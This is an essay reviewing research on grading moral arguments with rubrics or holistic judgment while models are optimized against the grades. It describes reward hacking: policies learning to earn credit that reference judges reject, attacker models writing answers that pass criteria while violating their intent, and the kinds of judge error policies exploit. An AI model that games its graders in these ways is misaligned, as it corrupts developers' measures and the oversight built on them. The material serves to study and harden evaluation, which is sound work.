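# Rubrics or Holistic Judgment: Grading Moral Arguments Under Optimization Pressure

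## Graders, optimizers and the two claims

A language model can write an argument on almost any moral question, and another can grade it. Developers use the grades partly to measure how well a model argues and partly to make it argue better, by keeping or reinforcing whatever earned a high grade. The second use can make the grades less reliable, because a grader that judges ordinary essays sensibly may misjudge essays from a model trained to earn its high grades.

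Optimization pressure means repeatedly selecting a model's outputs, or training the model, to get a higher score from a grader. The model being trained is the policy, and the person or model that applies the grading procedure is the judge. A judge can use a rubric, which is a list of explicit, weighted criteria, or give a holistic judgment, which is a single verdict on the whole answer, not computed from separate marks. The dispute is over which method tracks the quality of an argument for longer as the pressure rises.

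### Three ways to optimize against a grader

The most familiar optimizer is a writer who has read the criteria, such as a student with the marking scheme. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests this with an attacker model that reads a criterion and writes a response meant to score highly under it while violating its intent. The judge scores the response, and a separate verifier, who is told neither the attacker's strategy nor the score, decides whether the response is genuine.

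Best-of-*n* selection requires no knowledge of the criteria. A model writes *n* drafts, the judge scores them all, and the developer keeps the top one. Researchers measure the resulting pressure by KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. For best-of-*n* it equals log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 1.8 for 16 drafts, 5.9 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand. The number of drafts needed therefore grows roughly exponentially with the KL divergence.

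Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a small open model wrote 16 answers to each medical or scientific question, and a second model scored them. Training then made the answers that scored above the average for their group of 16 more likely. The policy usually gets the question and the score but not the rubric. Withholding the rubric gives it only limited protection. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that, for at least the first part of each training run, the answers policies gave without the rubric grew more like those they gave with the rubric in the prompt.

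### Rubric scores and single verdicts

The standard rubric score is a weighted fraction. In the notation of Gunjal and colleagues, criterion *j* has weight *w<sub>j</sub>*, and *c<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. In a rubric with one essential, two important and two optional criteria, the weights add up to 3.0. The formula doesn't require an answer to meet the essential criterion, so an answer that misses it but meets everything else scores 0.67, while one that meets only the essential criterion scores 0.33. Mahmoud and colleagues use a version that also allows negative weights for faults and gives credit for avoiding them.

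Additive scoring means marking each criterion separately and taking this weighted sum. In whole-checklist scoring, the judge sees all the criteria at once and gives a single score, so the method mixes rubric and holistic judgment. In purely holistic grading, the judge gets no criteria. In the simplest case, the judge reads the question and the answer and gives a number from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, another holistic method, the judge says which of two answers is better. Developers often collect many such choices and fit a reward model to them, which predicts with a single number how much people will like an answer.

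Criteria also differ in what it takes to meet them. An essay can meet a presence criterion just by including something, such as an objection or a mention of fairness. But the judge has to follow the reasoning to mark a criterion such as "The reply defeats the objection."

### Reward hacking and the rise-and-fall curve

Any score used in training, here called the training score, is a proxy for quality. To check whether quality is improving, researchers also grade the same outputs with a stronger or independent judge whose scores are not used in training. These are the reference scores. Reward hacking means raising the training score while the intended quality stalls or falls.

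The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of humans and defined true quality as its score. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized policies against the smaller models, and scored the results with the large one. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first, then peaked and fell.

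For best-of-*n* selection, with *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, the reference score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the data behind it. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β. At twice that distance, or four times the divergence, the gain is back to zero, and a developer who selects any harder ends up with answers worse than an unselected draft. For reinforcement learning the penalty term grows with the logarithm of *d* instead, but the shape is similar.

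Random error in the judge is not enough to explain why true quality falls instead of just flattening. Suppose the training score equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that selecting for the score then still selects for quality, only less efficiently, so quality never falls. If half the variance in scores is noise, an answer that scores two points above average is on average one point better. A fall therefore requires either noise that violates these assumptions or another kind of error, such as a systematic bias that the policy can learn to trigger. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and defines hacking as growth in the bias term during training. Biases toward length and flattery are typical.

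With more comparisons, a developer can usefully optimize further, but the number needed grows quickly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to fit the reward model and *K* is the divergence the developer allows. Doubling the useful *K* therefore means squaring *M*, say from a thousand comparisons to a million. The law doesn't cover written rubrics, but *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall in a policy trained on medical rubrics.

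Yang and colleagues also explain how to read such curves. A gap between the two scores proves little, because the reference judge is only another judge and one of the two may be stricter. A constant difference in strictness cannot make one score fall while the other rises, so that divergence is the warning sign. It could still mislead if the reference judge's errors shift as the policy changes.

### The two claims

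According to the fixed-target claim, explicit criteria make the optimizer's job easier. As Yang and colleagues write, "A criterion rewarded identically at every step is a stable target." Once the policy finds an easy trick that satisfies the criterion, every later step reinforces it. If the same generic criterion appears in many rubrics, the trick works on all of those questions. For example, a policy that opens each answer with a tidy bulleted summary gets credit for "well-organized" whatever the content. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, calls fixed criteria especially vulnerable to hacking because a changing policy develops faults that no one had in mind when writing the list. The case for holistic judgment follows fairly naturally, because if the credit for a paragraph depends on the rest of the essay, no single easy feature can reliably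 earn it.

But hardly anyone who trains models draws that last conclusion. Yang and colleagues themselves keep the rubric and vary which criteria count at each step.

Defenders of the inspectability claim reply that holistic judgments are noisier and just as exploitable, while criteria can at least be read, checked and repaired. *RubricBench* (2026) argues that opaque single scores encourage models to exploit length and superficial tone, and that explicit checks leave less to exploit. Gunjal and colleagues make the same criticism of reward models fitted to preferences, and add that models can also exploit formatting quirks and annotators' biases. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) goes furthest, describing rubric rewards as less prone to over-optimization than holistic ones, but only as background, citing earlier work. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research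 on faulty graders, offers more interesting support. It reports a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test of graders but trained better policies.

The claim about noise has good evidence. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites findings that single verdicts from language models vary a good deal for no visible reason. People are not much more consistent. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of .58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 reached .96.

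That last figure also supports the opposite case. Averaging over judges reduces noise, and by the argument above, noise slows progress without reversing it. But no amount of averaging removes a bias that all the judges share. So "noisier" is a weaker charge against holistic judgment than it sounds, and the case against it depends mostly on "just as exploitable". The comparison behind that claim is often lopsided, because the holistic grader in this literature is commonly a reward model fitted to preference data rather than a capable reader asked to assess a whole essay with care.

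The two camps also disagree less about the facts than about how to interpret them. Rao and Callison-Burch consider it an advantage that rubrics let a system target the criteria it fails, but under the fixed-target claim this targeting is the problem. Both claims could be true if rubric criteria are quicker to exploit but the exploits are easier to detect. What matters in practice is then whether people repair a rubric faster than the policy finds the next gap. To make repairs, they also need to know whether the judge or the rubric failed. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish cases where the judge credits a criterion that the answer does not meet from cases where the judge marks correctly but the rubric omits something important. A better judge helps only in the first case.

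Teachers debated rubrics and holistic judgment long before language models existed. Rubrics come from educational measurement, where, according to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, they were a remedy for the halo effect, the tendency of one striking feature to color a marker's view of everything else. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, borrow from that field a scale that runs from a single overall judgment, through separately scored dimensions, to yes-or-no items. Royce Sadler, an Australian scholar of assessment, made the opposing case in "Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading" (2009). He argued that no list fixed in advance can include everything relevant to the quality of a particular piece of work, and that markers who combine criteria sometimes reach a grade that contradicts their own judgment of the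 whole. He was concerned with the validity of grades for ordinary students. Optimization makes the problem worse, because a policy can neglect whatever the list omits without lowering its score.

### Why moral arguments are harder to grade

Most of the training experiments come from medicine, science and mathematics. Mathematical problems often have an answer to check against, and for open medical questions physicians can at least list facts that a good reply must contain. In ethics, competent judges disagree about the conclusion. Two philosophers may disagree about whether a hospital should ever draw lots for treatment and still agree that a certain essay in favor is excellent. The grader therefore has to assess how well an essay supports its conclusion, not whether the conclusion is right.

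Law is the nearest field with a worked-out practice. According to Nagl, German examination law forbids examiners to mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, even if they would have decided the case differently. The rule protects only the result, so a defensible solution with thin reasoning can still score poorly. Nagl therefore recommends criteria that credit the argument rather than the bare result.

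This may be hard for model judges. Nagl cites a study of Thai bar-exam essays that looked at points the grading rules didn't cover and on which the three human examiners had split. Of 26 model judges, 22 scored in or near the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, even though it was defensible. An ethics grader with the same tendency would reward essays for agreeing with most people, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to argue for the majority view.

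The lack of an answer key also weakens the reference score. The reference was correct by definition in the 2022 experiments, but for a moral essay it is another contestable opinion, perhaps with the same leanings as the training judge. This makes it more important to run held-out audits, which check quality using judges or criteria that never influence training or selection.

Two invented essays illustrate the difference a grader has to detect. Both are about a hospital that has enough of a drug for forty of the hundred patients who will die without it, and whether it should allot the doses by lottery.

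Essay A defends the lottery with one argument. Every patient has an equal claim to be saved, and since the hospital cannot meet all the claims, giving each patient an equal chance is the closest it can come to honoring them equally. A ranking would let a slight difference between two patients decide who is saved. The essay then takes up the strongest objection, that a lottery may pass over someone with decades to gain in favor of someone who will live a few months. It concedes that such a large difference matters, and limits the lottery to patients whose prospects doctors cannot reliably tell apart. It explains that the argument still holds within that group because nobody in it has a stronger claim.

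Essay B is about as long and also favors a lottery. It mentions fairness, total benefit, medical need, age, dependents, past contribution to society, public trust and the cost of administration. It notes that utilitarians and Kantians would approach the question differently and that some people find lotteries arbitrary. It concludes that a well-designed lottery strikes the best balance, but it gives no reason to think that any of these considerations favors a lottery or outweighs another.

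A reader who thinks lotteries are a mistake should still rate essay A above essay B. But B's score is easier to raise under a rubric that only checks whether certain elements are present, because each new consideration takes half a sentence to add and doesn't have to fit with the others.

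## Writing criteria for a moral argument and testing them

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to grade moral reasoning by explicit criteria. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models, and contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. For these, 53 experts with backgrounds in moral philosophy, 64% of whom had doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons. The model advises a person in 59% of the dilemmas, and in the rest an AI system has to act by itself.

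Each case has between 20 and 49 criteria. Each criterion had to test one thing, allow a yes or no answer, and fit most good answers to the case rather than a single line of argument. Writers also had to stay neutral between moral theories. A second expert then edited each rubric, splitting criteria that tested two things, merging duplicates, and deleting any that assumed a claim many moral philosophers reject. Most criteria therefore leave the conclusion open, although writers could require a particular answer, mostly in cases where the AI system itself acts.

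The experts gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3. A weight of +3 means that an answer is fundamentally flawed without the element, and a negative weight marks a fault. Fewer than one criterion in ten is negative. The score is the additive kind, with credit for avoiding faults:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\, g_j}{\sum_j |w_j|}$$

Here *g<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise.

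The experts also sorted the criteria into five dimensions. "Identifying" (39% of the criteria) covers noticing what is morally relevant, and "Logical Process" (24%) covers explaining how the considerations bear on one another and on the conclusion. "Helpful Outcome" (16%) covers guidance on what to do, "Clear Process" (13%) covers orderly and well-supported reasoning, and "Harmless Outcome" (8%) covers avoiding illegal or harmful advice.

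A language model marks each answer one criterion at a time and is told to reply only yes or no. To check its marking, two experts independently marked answers to 100 of the cases. Their agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Chiu and colleagues chose an open model, GPT-oss-120b, as the judge. It scored 76.3 out of 100 against the experts' marks, on a measure that balances wrongly granted marks against wrongly withheld ones and takes the worst result across several groups of answers. GPT-5 cost about eighty times as much and scored 77.5, so using a stronger judge, at least among those available in 2025, did little to improve the marking.

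### What one rubric rewards

In one dilemma, the reader leads a Himalayan expedition that has a single chance to collect data on altitude sickness. Alex, the most reliable climber, is showing mild confusion. Maya, the team's physiologist and Alex's friend, wants to continue and says she can monitor him. The leader has minutes to decide whether to go on or turn back.

The rubric has twenty criteria. The table lists seven of them in shortened form, with the experts' label for each and what an answer must do to earn the credit.

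| Criterion | Weight | Label | How an answer earns the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies Alex as the strongest climber | +2 | Clear Process | Mentions it |
| Concedes that Maya seems to want to go on | +3 | Clear Process | Mentions it |
| Considers that turning back endangers the grant | +2 | Logical Process | Mentions it |
| States a clear conclusion | +3 | Helpful Outcome | Mentions it |
| Weighs at least two competing values | +3 | Identifying | Compares them, on a strict reading |
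| Explains how the reasoning justifies the conclusion | +3 | Helpful Outcome | Supports the conclusion |
| Recommends leaving Alex behind with Maya | −3 | Harmless Outcome | Leaves it out |

Sorted this way, fifteen of the twenty are presence criteria, and they carry 37 of the 51 points. Three criteria (the two in the table and one that requires the conclusion to fit the values in the analysis) test support, for 8 points. The last 6 points are for avoiding two faults. An essay that mentions everything on the list, avoids both faults and supports nothing would score 43 out of 51, or 84%. An essay that argues closely from the leader's duty to a sick colleague, but skips the grant, the reputations, Maya's wishes and the other particulars that make up ten of the presence criteria, would score 53% even if it met every other criterion.

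The sorting involves some judgment. For example, one criterion requires an essay to point out that if the strongest climber is ill, the others may soon be in danger too. Making this point takes a little reasoning, but the essay doesn't have to use it for anything.

The experts' labels also don't distinguish making a point from supporting it. All seven Logical Process criteria in the Himalayan rubric are particular points to raise, mostly consequences of going on or turning back. In another case, students have come to depend on an AI chess tutor, and one Logical Process criterion is to point out that students who stop thinking for themselves will do worse in tournaments. Gemini 2.5 Pro discussed the students' learning but didn't make that connection, so it failed the criterion. Across the benchmark, models met a smaller share of the Logical Process criteria than of any other kind. Chiu and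 colleagues interpret this as weakness in moral logic, but some of the shortfall may just be failure to mention the points the experts had in mind.

They did see that coverage favors length. For their main results, they grade the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and the largest model did not score highest in any of the five model families they compared. They suggest that smaller models spell out more steps, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. Their alternative score multiplies the result by 1,000 and divides it by the average length in characters. The largest model leads in four of the five families on that score. This correction penalizes padding, but it penalizes a developed argument just as much. It would not separate the two lottery essays, which are about equally long.

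Chiu and colleagues also tested whether rubric scores distinguish good reasoning from bad. Experts wrote weak, middling and strong arguments of about 500 words for 30 of the cases, and the scores differed significantly. But the instructions for a weak argument were to ignore important considerations and miss affected parties, while those for a strong one were to cover them all. The weak essays therefore had less coverage as well as worse reasoning. Nobody wrote one that covered everything but supported nothing, so this was an easier test than essay B would be.

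A second group of experts wrote strong arguments for the opposite conclusions. The two sets of strong essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. Thirty cases are too few to rule out a modest bias, but the result is direct evidence that a rubric can be fairly neutral about an essay's conclusion. Any grader of moral arguments needs this kind of evidence. If the averages are on the 0-to-1 scale that the scoring rule implies, the experts' strong essays earned only a little over half the credit.

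### Lists score higher than arguments

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the disappointing scores that *MoReBench* reported for leading models understate the models' ability. They gave models the experts' task instead, asking each to write a rubric for a dilemma, and had the benchmark's judge check whether the model's rubric included each point in the human one. The table compares the results on 100 cases with the scores of the same models' argued answers, as percentages of the human rubric's weight.

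| Model | Its list of criteria | Its argued answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The lists hardly distinguish strong models from weak ones. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, listed more of the experts' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on the argued answers, every small model scored at least 9.8 points below every large one. Naming the considerations in a dilemma seems to be easy for almost any language model, but models differ in how many of those considerations they include in an answer.

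A developer who trains on such a rubric risks raising a model's score without improving its reasoning. Even a small model can probably produce most of what the presence criteria reward, so the easiest way for it to score higher is to write more of it down. Hiding the rubric would conceal little from such a model. As Zhu and Lazar themselves write, "Moral reasoning is not a matter of enumerating as many considerations as possible."

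The size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because the judge applied a different standard to each column. For an argued answer, it decided whether the text met the criterion. For a list, it decided whether any item expressed "the same underlying evaluative point", even in different or opposite terms, which is an easier standard. For negative criteria, an answer got credit for avoiding a fault, while a list got credit for naming it. Nobody submitted a list as an answer, so the 89% is not a benchmark score for lists, and nobody trained a model on either score. The comparison shows that models can produce the points for such a list, but not whether training would lead them to do so.

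Zhu and Lazar also looked at how a criterion's wording affects the marks. They matched 5,181 pairs of human and model criteria with nearly the same meaning, and had the judge mark one answer against both. Answers met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the model ones. Their examples show why. In a case about retracting a scientific paper, the human criterion requires an answer to consider the legal consequences of acting without the first author's consent and to explain how they affect the reasoning. The model criterion requires it only to acknowledge the legal risks, such as a defamation suit. The same answer failed the human criterion and passed the model one.

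Zhu and Lazar count the extra demand as a defect because it puts two requirements into one criterion, and under the benchmark's rules they are right. But the clause about affecting the reasoning is the only part of either criterion that tests support. Cutting it makes the marking cleaner but the criterion easier to exploit. It would be better to split the criterion in two, with one part testing whether the answer identifies the risk and the other testing whether the risk affects its reasoning.

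Their largest result shows the same tension. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 public criteria against the benchmark's rule that a criterion should fit most good answers, and rewrote those that broke it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together, the two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. When Zhu and Lazar rescored five of those 13 models separately on changed and unchanged criteria, the three large ones rose from 58.5 to 96.3 on the changed criteria and stayed at 87 on the unchanged ones.

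One of the rewritten criteria comes from a case about someone reluctant to take medication. The original required an answer to explain that refusing leaves the therapist without a clear way forward. The new version requires it only to address the practical implications of refusing, including for treatment options and future care. Zhu and Lazar are right that failing the original is weak evidence about a model's moral reasoning, since an excellent essay could easily leave out the therapist's predicament. But "addresses" is a weaker requirement than "explains", and almost any relevant sentence will satisfy the new version.

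Both versions have problems as training targets. The original rewards a policy for guessing one particular point. The rewrite is fairer but nearly useless, because a criterion that some 96% of answers already meet seldom favors one answer over another. The training method that Gunjal and colleagues used relies only on differences within a group of answers, so a criterion that all of them meet would have no effect.

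The 44% also depends on which model applies the rule. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three models that Zhu and Lazar tried on a sample, and all three found a violation in only 24% of cases. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge a larger gap. Testing whether a recommendation follows from the reasoning would require checks for fallacies and incoherence, which they consider beyond the current rubric method. Their data suggest that criteria could do somewhat better here. Among points found in only one of the two rubrics for a case, those about connecting reasoning to the conclusion appeared 816 times in the model rubrics and 102 times in the human ones. The experts had apparently focused their criteria on the particulars of each case.

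### Attacking a criterion before using it

One way to test a rubric is to ask a model to write a bad answer that passes. If the model can write one, a policy in training may find one too. This test is more direct than reading the rubric carefully, which won't reliably show how a policy could exploit it.

Roy and colleagues turned this test into a measurement. Their attacker writes 500 responses against each criterion, and an attack succeeds if the judge gives the response at least 7 out of 10 and the separate verifier finds that it violates the criterion's intent. The share of successful attacks is the verified fool rate:

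$$\text{VFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge 7]\; v_i$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the judge's score for attack *i*, and *v<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the verifier calls it an exploit and 0 if not.

The rate was 46.4% for the general-purpose criteria that Roy and colleagues derived from people's choices between answers, and between 30% and 52% for rubrics from five other methods. Agreement among judges did not reliably predict which rubrics would hold up. Judges agreed well on the rubric that attackers fooled most often and agreed least on the one they fooled least often, although another rubric had both good agreement and a relatively low rate. Several judges can agree because they all make the same mistake, so a developer who checks only whether judges give consistent marks can miss it.

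Roy and colleagues then had a model repair the criteria using the attacks that had worked. The model could add a clause on what not to reward, cap the score when some element is missing, split a criterion in two, or replace an abstract word with something observable. They kept a revision only if it lowered the fool rate on separate data without greatly reducing agreement among judges. This brought the rate down to 36.0%, with agreement almost unchanged. When they dropped the condition on agreement, the rate fell to about 30%, but agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.49. Some of the protection came from wording that judges found harder to apply consistently.

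They also found that detailed criteria can be easier to attack than vague ones, because the attacker can see from them exactly what to produce. They tightened the detail rather than removing it. The rewriting in Zhu and Lazar's study instead made the criteria more general, and nobody has measured how this affected the fool rate.

These rates are rough. When the verifier called a response an exploit, a majority of three human annotators agreed 72.7% of the time. If that rate held throughout, people would recognize only about 34 of the initial 46.4 percentage points as exploits. But a stronger attacker might find exploits that this one missed. Roy and colleagues did not train a policy on the repaired criteria, so their results cover deliberate attacks but don't show what training would discover.

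*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the whole rubric for a question instead of single criteria. An attacker writes a deliberately flawed answer that should still pass every criterion. If a judge gives it full credit, a second model checks that the flaw is real and seriously harms the answer. A repair model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the flawed answer now loses credit and a reviewer finds the valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

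The rubrics were tested on pairs of answers where the better one was already known, mostly in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and chat. Rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average. After attack and repair, this rose to 77.1%, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain did not come from longer rubrics.

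The gain came from making the model write deliberately defective answers, and asking it to criticize its own rubric was a poor substitute. In one weaker version of the method, the attacker only described possible defects without writing an answer, and accuracy reached just 71.7%. On a set of difficult chat questions, this version was less accurate than the unrepaired rubrics, perhaps because the repairs guarded against imaginary faults and penalized good answers. In a second weaker version, the attacker wrote answers that passed but had no deliberate defect, and accuracy was 72.8%.

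Yang, Zhang and colleagues then used their rubrics to train three small models on 2,000 user questions. Their method gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics. Its lead held on every measure that adjusts for length or formatting, so longer or tidier answers alone do not explain it. They rightly call the results indirect evidence about reward hacking, since they did not track whether true quality fell as the training score rose.

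Another approach is to look for omissions by changing who writes the criteria. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have one model write a few weighted criteria from each of five points of view: a user, an expert in the field, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. They then pool the criteria and remove exact duplicates. Their example is a request to analyze the strategy and history of every company listed on NASDAQ. A rubric from a single generic evaluator rewards briefly covering one company after another, while the pooled rubric rewards admitting that the task is impractical, setting a scope and avoiding claims that nobody could check.

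Pooling picked the better of competing answers more often than the strongest alternative on all three benchmarks, by 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points depending on the model and benchmark. When used as a training reward, it beat the best single-voice rubric by 1.7 points on a test of open-ended tasks and by 3.4 points on a set of hard medical questions.

For moral arguments, this method has a risk that isn't apparent in the NASDAQ example. A utilitarian, a nurse and a patient's relative would each think of something the others miss, but if each adds more points to mention, the pooled rubric will favor essay B even more strongly. Near-duplicate criteria make this worse, because under optimization one sentence can earn the same credit several times. Fu and colleagues keep them on purpose, reasoning that a concern several roles share is probably important. Pooling fills gaps in a rubric, but the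 pooled criteria still need adversarial testing.

None of the three methods was built for moral arguments, and the hardest step to carry over is confirming that a bad answer is really bad. In one *Rubric Armor* example, an answer puts Paris in Asia, which any competent checker will recognize as a defect. But a checker who thinks lotteries are wrong may see a defect in every defense of one, and the repair would then build that opinion into the rubric. The opposing essays that Chiu and colleagues collected suggest a safeguard, which is to reject any repair that lowers the score of a strong essay on either side.

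### "Considers an opposing view"

Almost any rubric for moral essays will include a criterion like this one. A bad answer about the hospital lottery can pass it with one sentence saying that some people find lotteries arbitrary, which essay B already contains.

If the developer changes the criterion to "states a serious objection and replies to it", the attacker can write that patients might cheat in the draw, but that the hospital can supervise it. This meets the criterion, since cheating is serious and the objection gets a reply, but the objection has no bearing on whether a fair lottery would be right.

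A tighter version requires an objection that would undermine the main argument if it were sound, and a reason why the objection fails. This time the attacker picks the right objection, that a lottery may pass over someone with decades to gain, and replies that this doesn't matter because every patient has an equal claim. But claims may not be equal when the benefits differ so much, so the reply only repeats the disputed premise. This version also wrongly fails essay A, which concedes the objection and limits the lottery to patients with similar prospects, because that is better reasoning than a forced rebuttal.

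So the criterion needs to change again, to require that the essay either answer the objection with a reason that doesn't assume the disputed premise or narrow its conclusion to cases the objection doesn't apply to. In theory, the revised criterion passes essay A and fails essay B and all the attacks so far.

Whether it does so in practice depends on the judge. To apply the new wording, a judge has to find the main argument, work out which premise the objection threatens and check whether the reply relies on that premise. A judge that can't do this still has to answer yes or no, and it may go by signs that usually accompany a good reply, such as a "however", a reasonably long paragraph or a confident tone. A policy can learn to produce those signs, and the criterion would then work as a presence criterion even though it is worded as a test of support. In Mahmoud and colleagues' terms, the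 fault would now be in the judge rather than the rubric, and further rewording may not fix it.

The developer should therefore test each revision on the same judge that will grade essays in training. A small set of essays is enough to start: essay A, essay B, each successful attack, and a strong essay against lotteries that handles its own best objection well. The two strong essays should pass and the rest should fail, over repeated runs. If the judge can't do this, the developer can try splitting the task, so that the judge first writes down the premise the objection disputes and then decides whether the reply assumes it. If that fails too, it is better to drop the criterion than to train on it, because the policy would learn from the judge's mistakes.

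## What models learn when trained against a rubric

A policy in training can end up using the same tricks as an attacker model, even though it isn't meant to fool the judge. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at the data-labeling company Scale AI published a study measuring how much this happens.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics that language models wrote. They used the same training method as Gunjal and colleagues, with 16 answers to each prompt.

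They trained twice on each set of prompts, changing only the judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, and the strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which also marks the answers in *MoReBench*. Both used additive scoring. A reference panel of three more capable models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. An answer earned reference credit for a criterion only if all three panel models agreed that the answer met it.

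The weak judge looked usable on the untrained model's answers. It agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared all five grading models with human experts on a separate set of answers, using a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The weak judge scored about 75 out of 100, and the strong judge and the panel members all scored about 80.

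### Credit that the panel rejects

Under the weak judge, the training score kept rising almost to the end of each run. In medicine, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about halfway through the run, then fell to 0.36.

To find out how much of the rise came from the judge's mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an exploitation rate. They tested the policy on 300 prompts after every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

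$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

Here *w<sub>i,k</sub>* is the weight of criterion *k* for prompt *i*, *N<sub>i,k</sub>* is 1 if the credit is new, and *J<sub>i,k</sub>* is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%. Yang and colleagues track a similar share but count all credited criteria, old and new.

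Under the weak judge, the rate climbed from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. According to the panel, most of what the weak judge newly credited by the end was missing from the policy's answers. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

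The strong judge's rate may be ordinary error, though Mahmoud and colleagues count it as remaining hacking. Before any training, this judge wrongly credited about 5% of all medical criteria, and the untrained answers met roughly 30% of them. About one credit in six was therefore already a mistake, close to the rate during training. The strong judge also agreed with the human experts as closely as the panel did, so the panel isn't clearly right when the two disagree. The weak judge's rate is better evidence of hacking because it grew.

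This fits the 58 studies surveyed in *Checking the Checkers*, where random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a policy could find and reproduce led to plateaus or collapse. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be during training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* adds experimental support, reliably reproducing hacking by building known biases into a judge.

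HealthBench, an outside benchmark that grades responses in medical conversations against physician-written rubrics, showed the same split. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. It still scored higher on these rubrics than it had at the start. The policy trained with the strong judge peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

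### Three errors that judges make

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the judge's explanation and the panel's objections and described the mistake in one sentence. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of error came up about equally often. The examples below are invented and use the hospital lottery.

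In 36.0% of cases, the judge gave full credit when an essay met only part of a compound criterion. Suppose a criterion requires an essay to say which patients a lottery might disadvantage and to explain why the lottery is still fair to them. An essay could get full credit for saying that a lottery may pass over the young, without explaining why that is fair.

In 34.6% of cases, the judge supplied something the answer left unstated. For example, a criterion might require an explanation of why equal claims call for equal chances, while the answer states only that all patients have equal claims, so the hospital should hold a lottery. The judge can easily work out the missing step, and credits the answer with it.

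In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted points that only loosely matched the criterion. For example, a criterion might require the argument that a lottery stops slight differences between patients from deciding who is saved, while the essay argues that a lottery stops staff from favoring their friends. Both points are about fairness, but the second supports any strict rule, including a ranking, so it gives no particular reason to draw lots.

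The mix of errors hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors. Training didn't create new kinds of error, so a developer can test a judge for these three before using it. In the largest group, 32.9% of cases, the judge accepted one required element and overlooked another. Splitting compound criteria in two would help with these cases.

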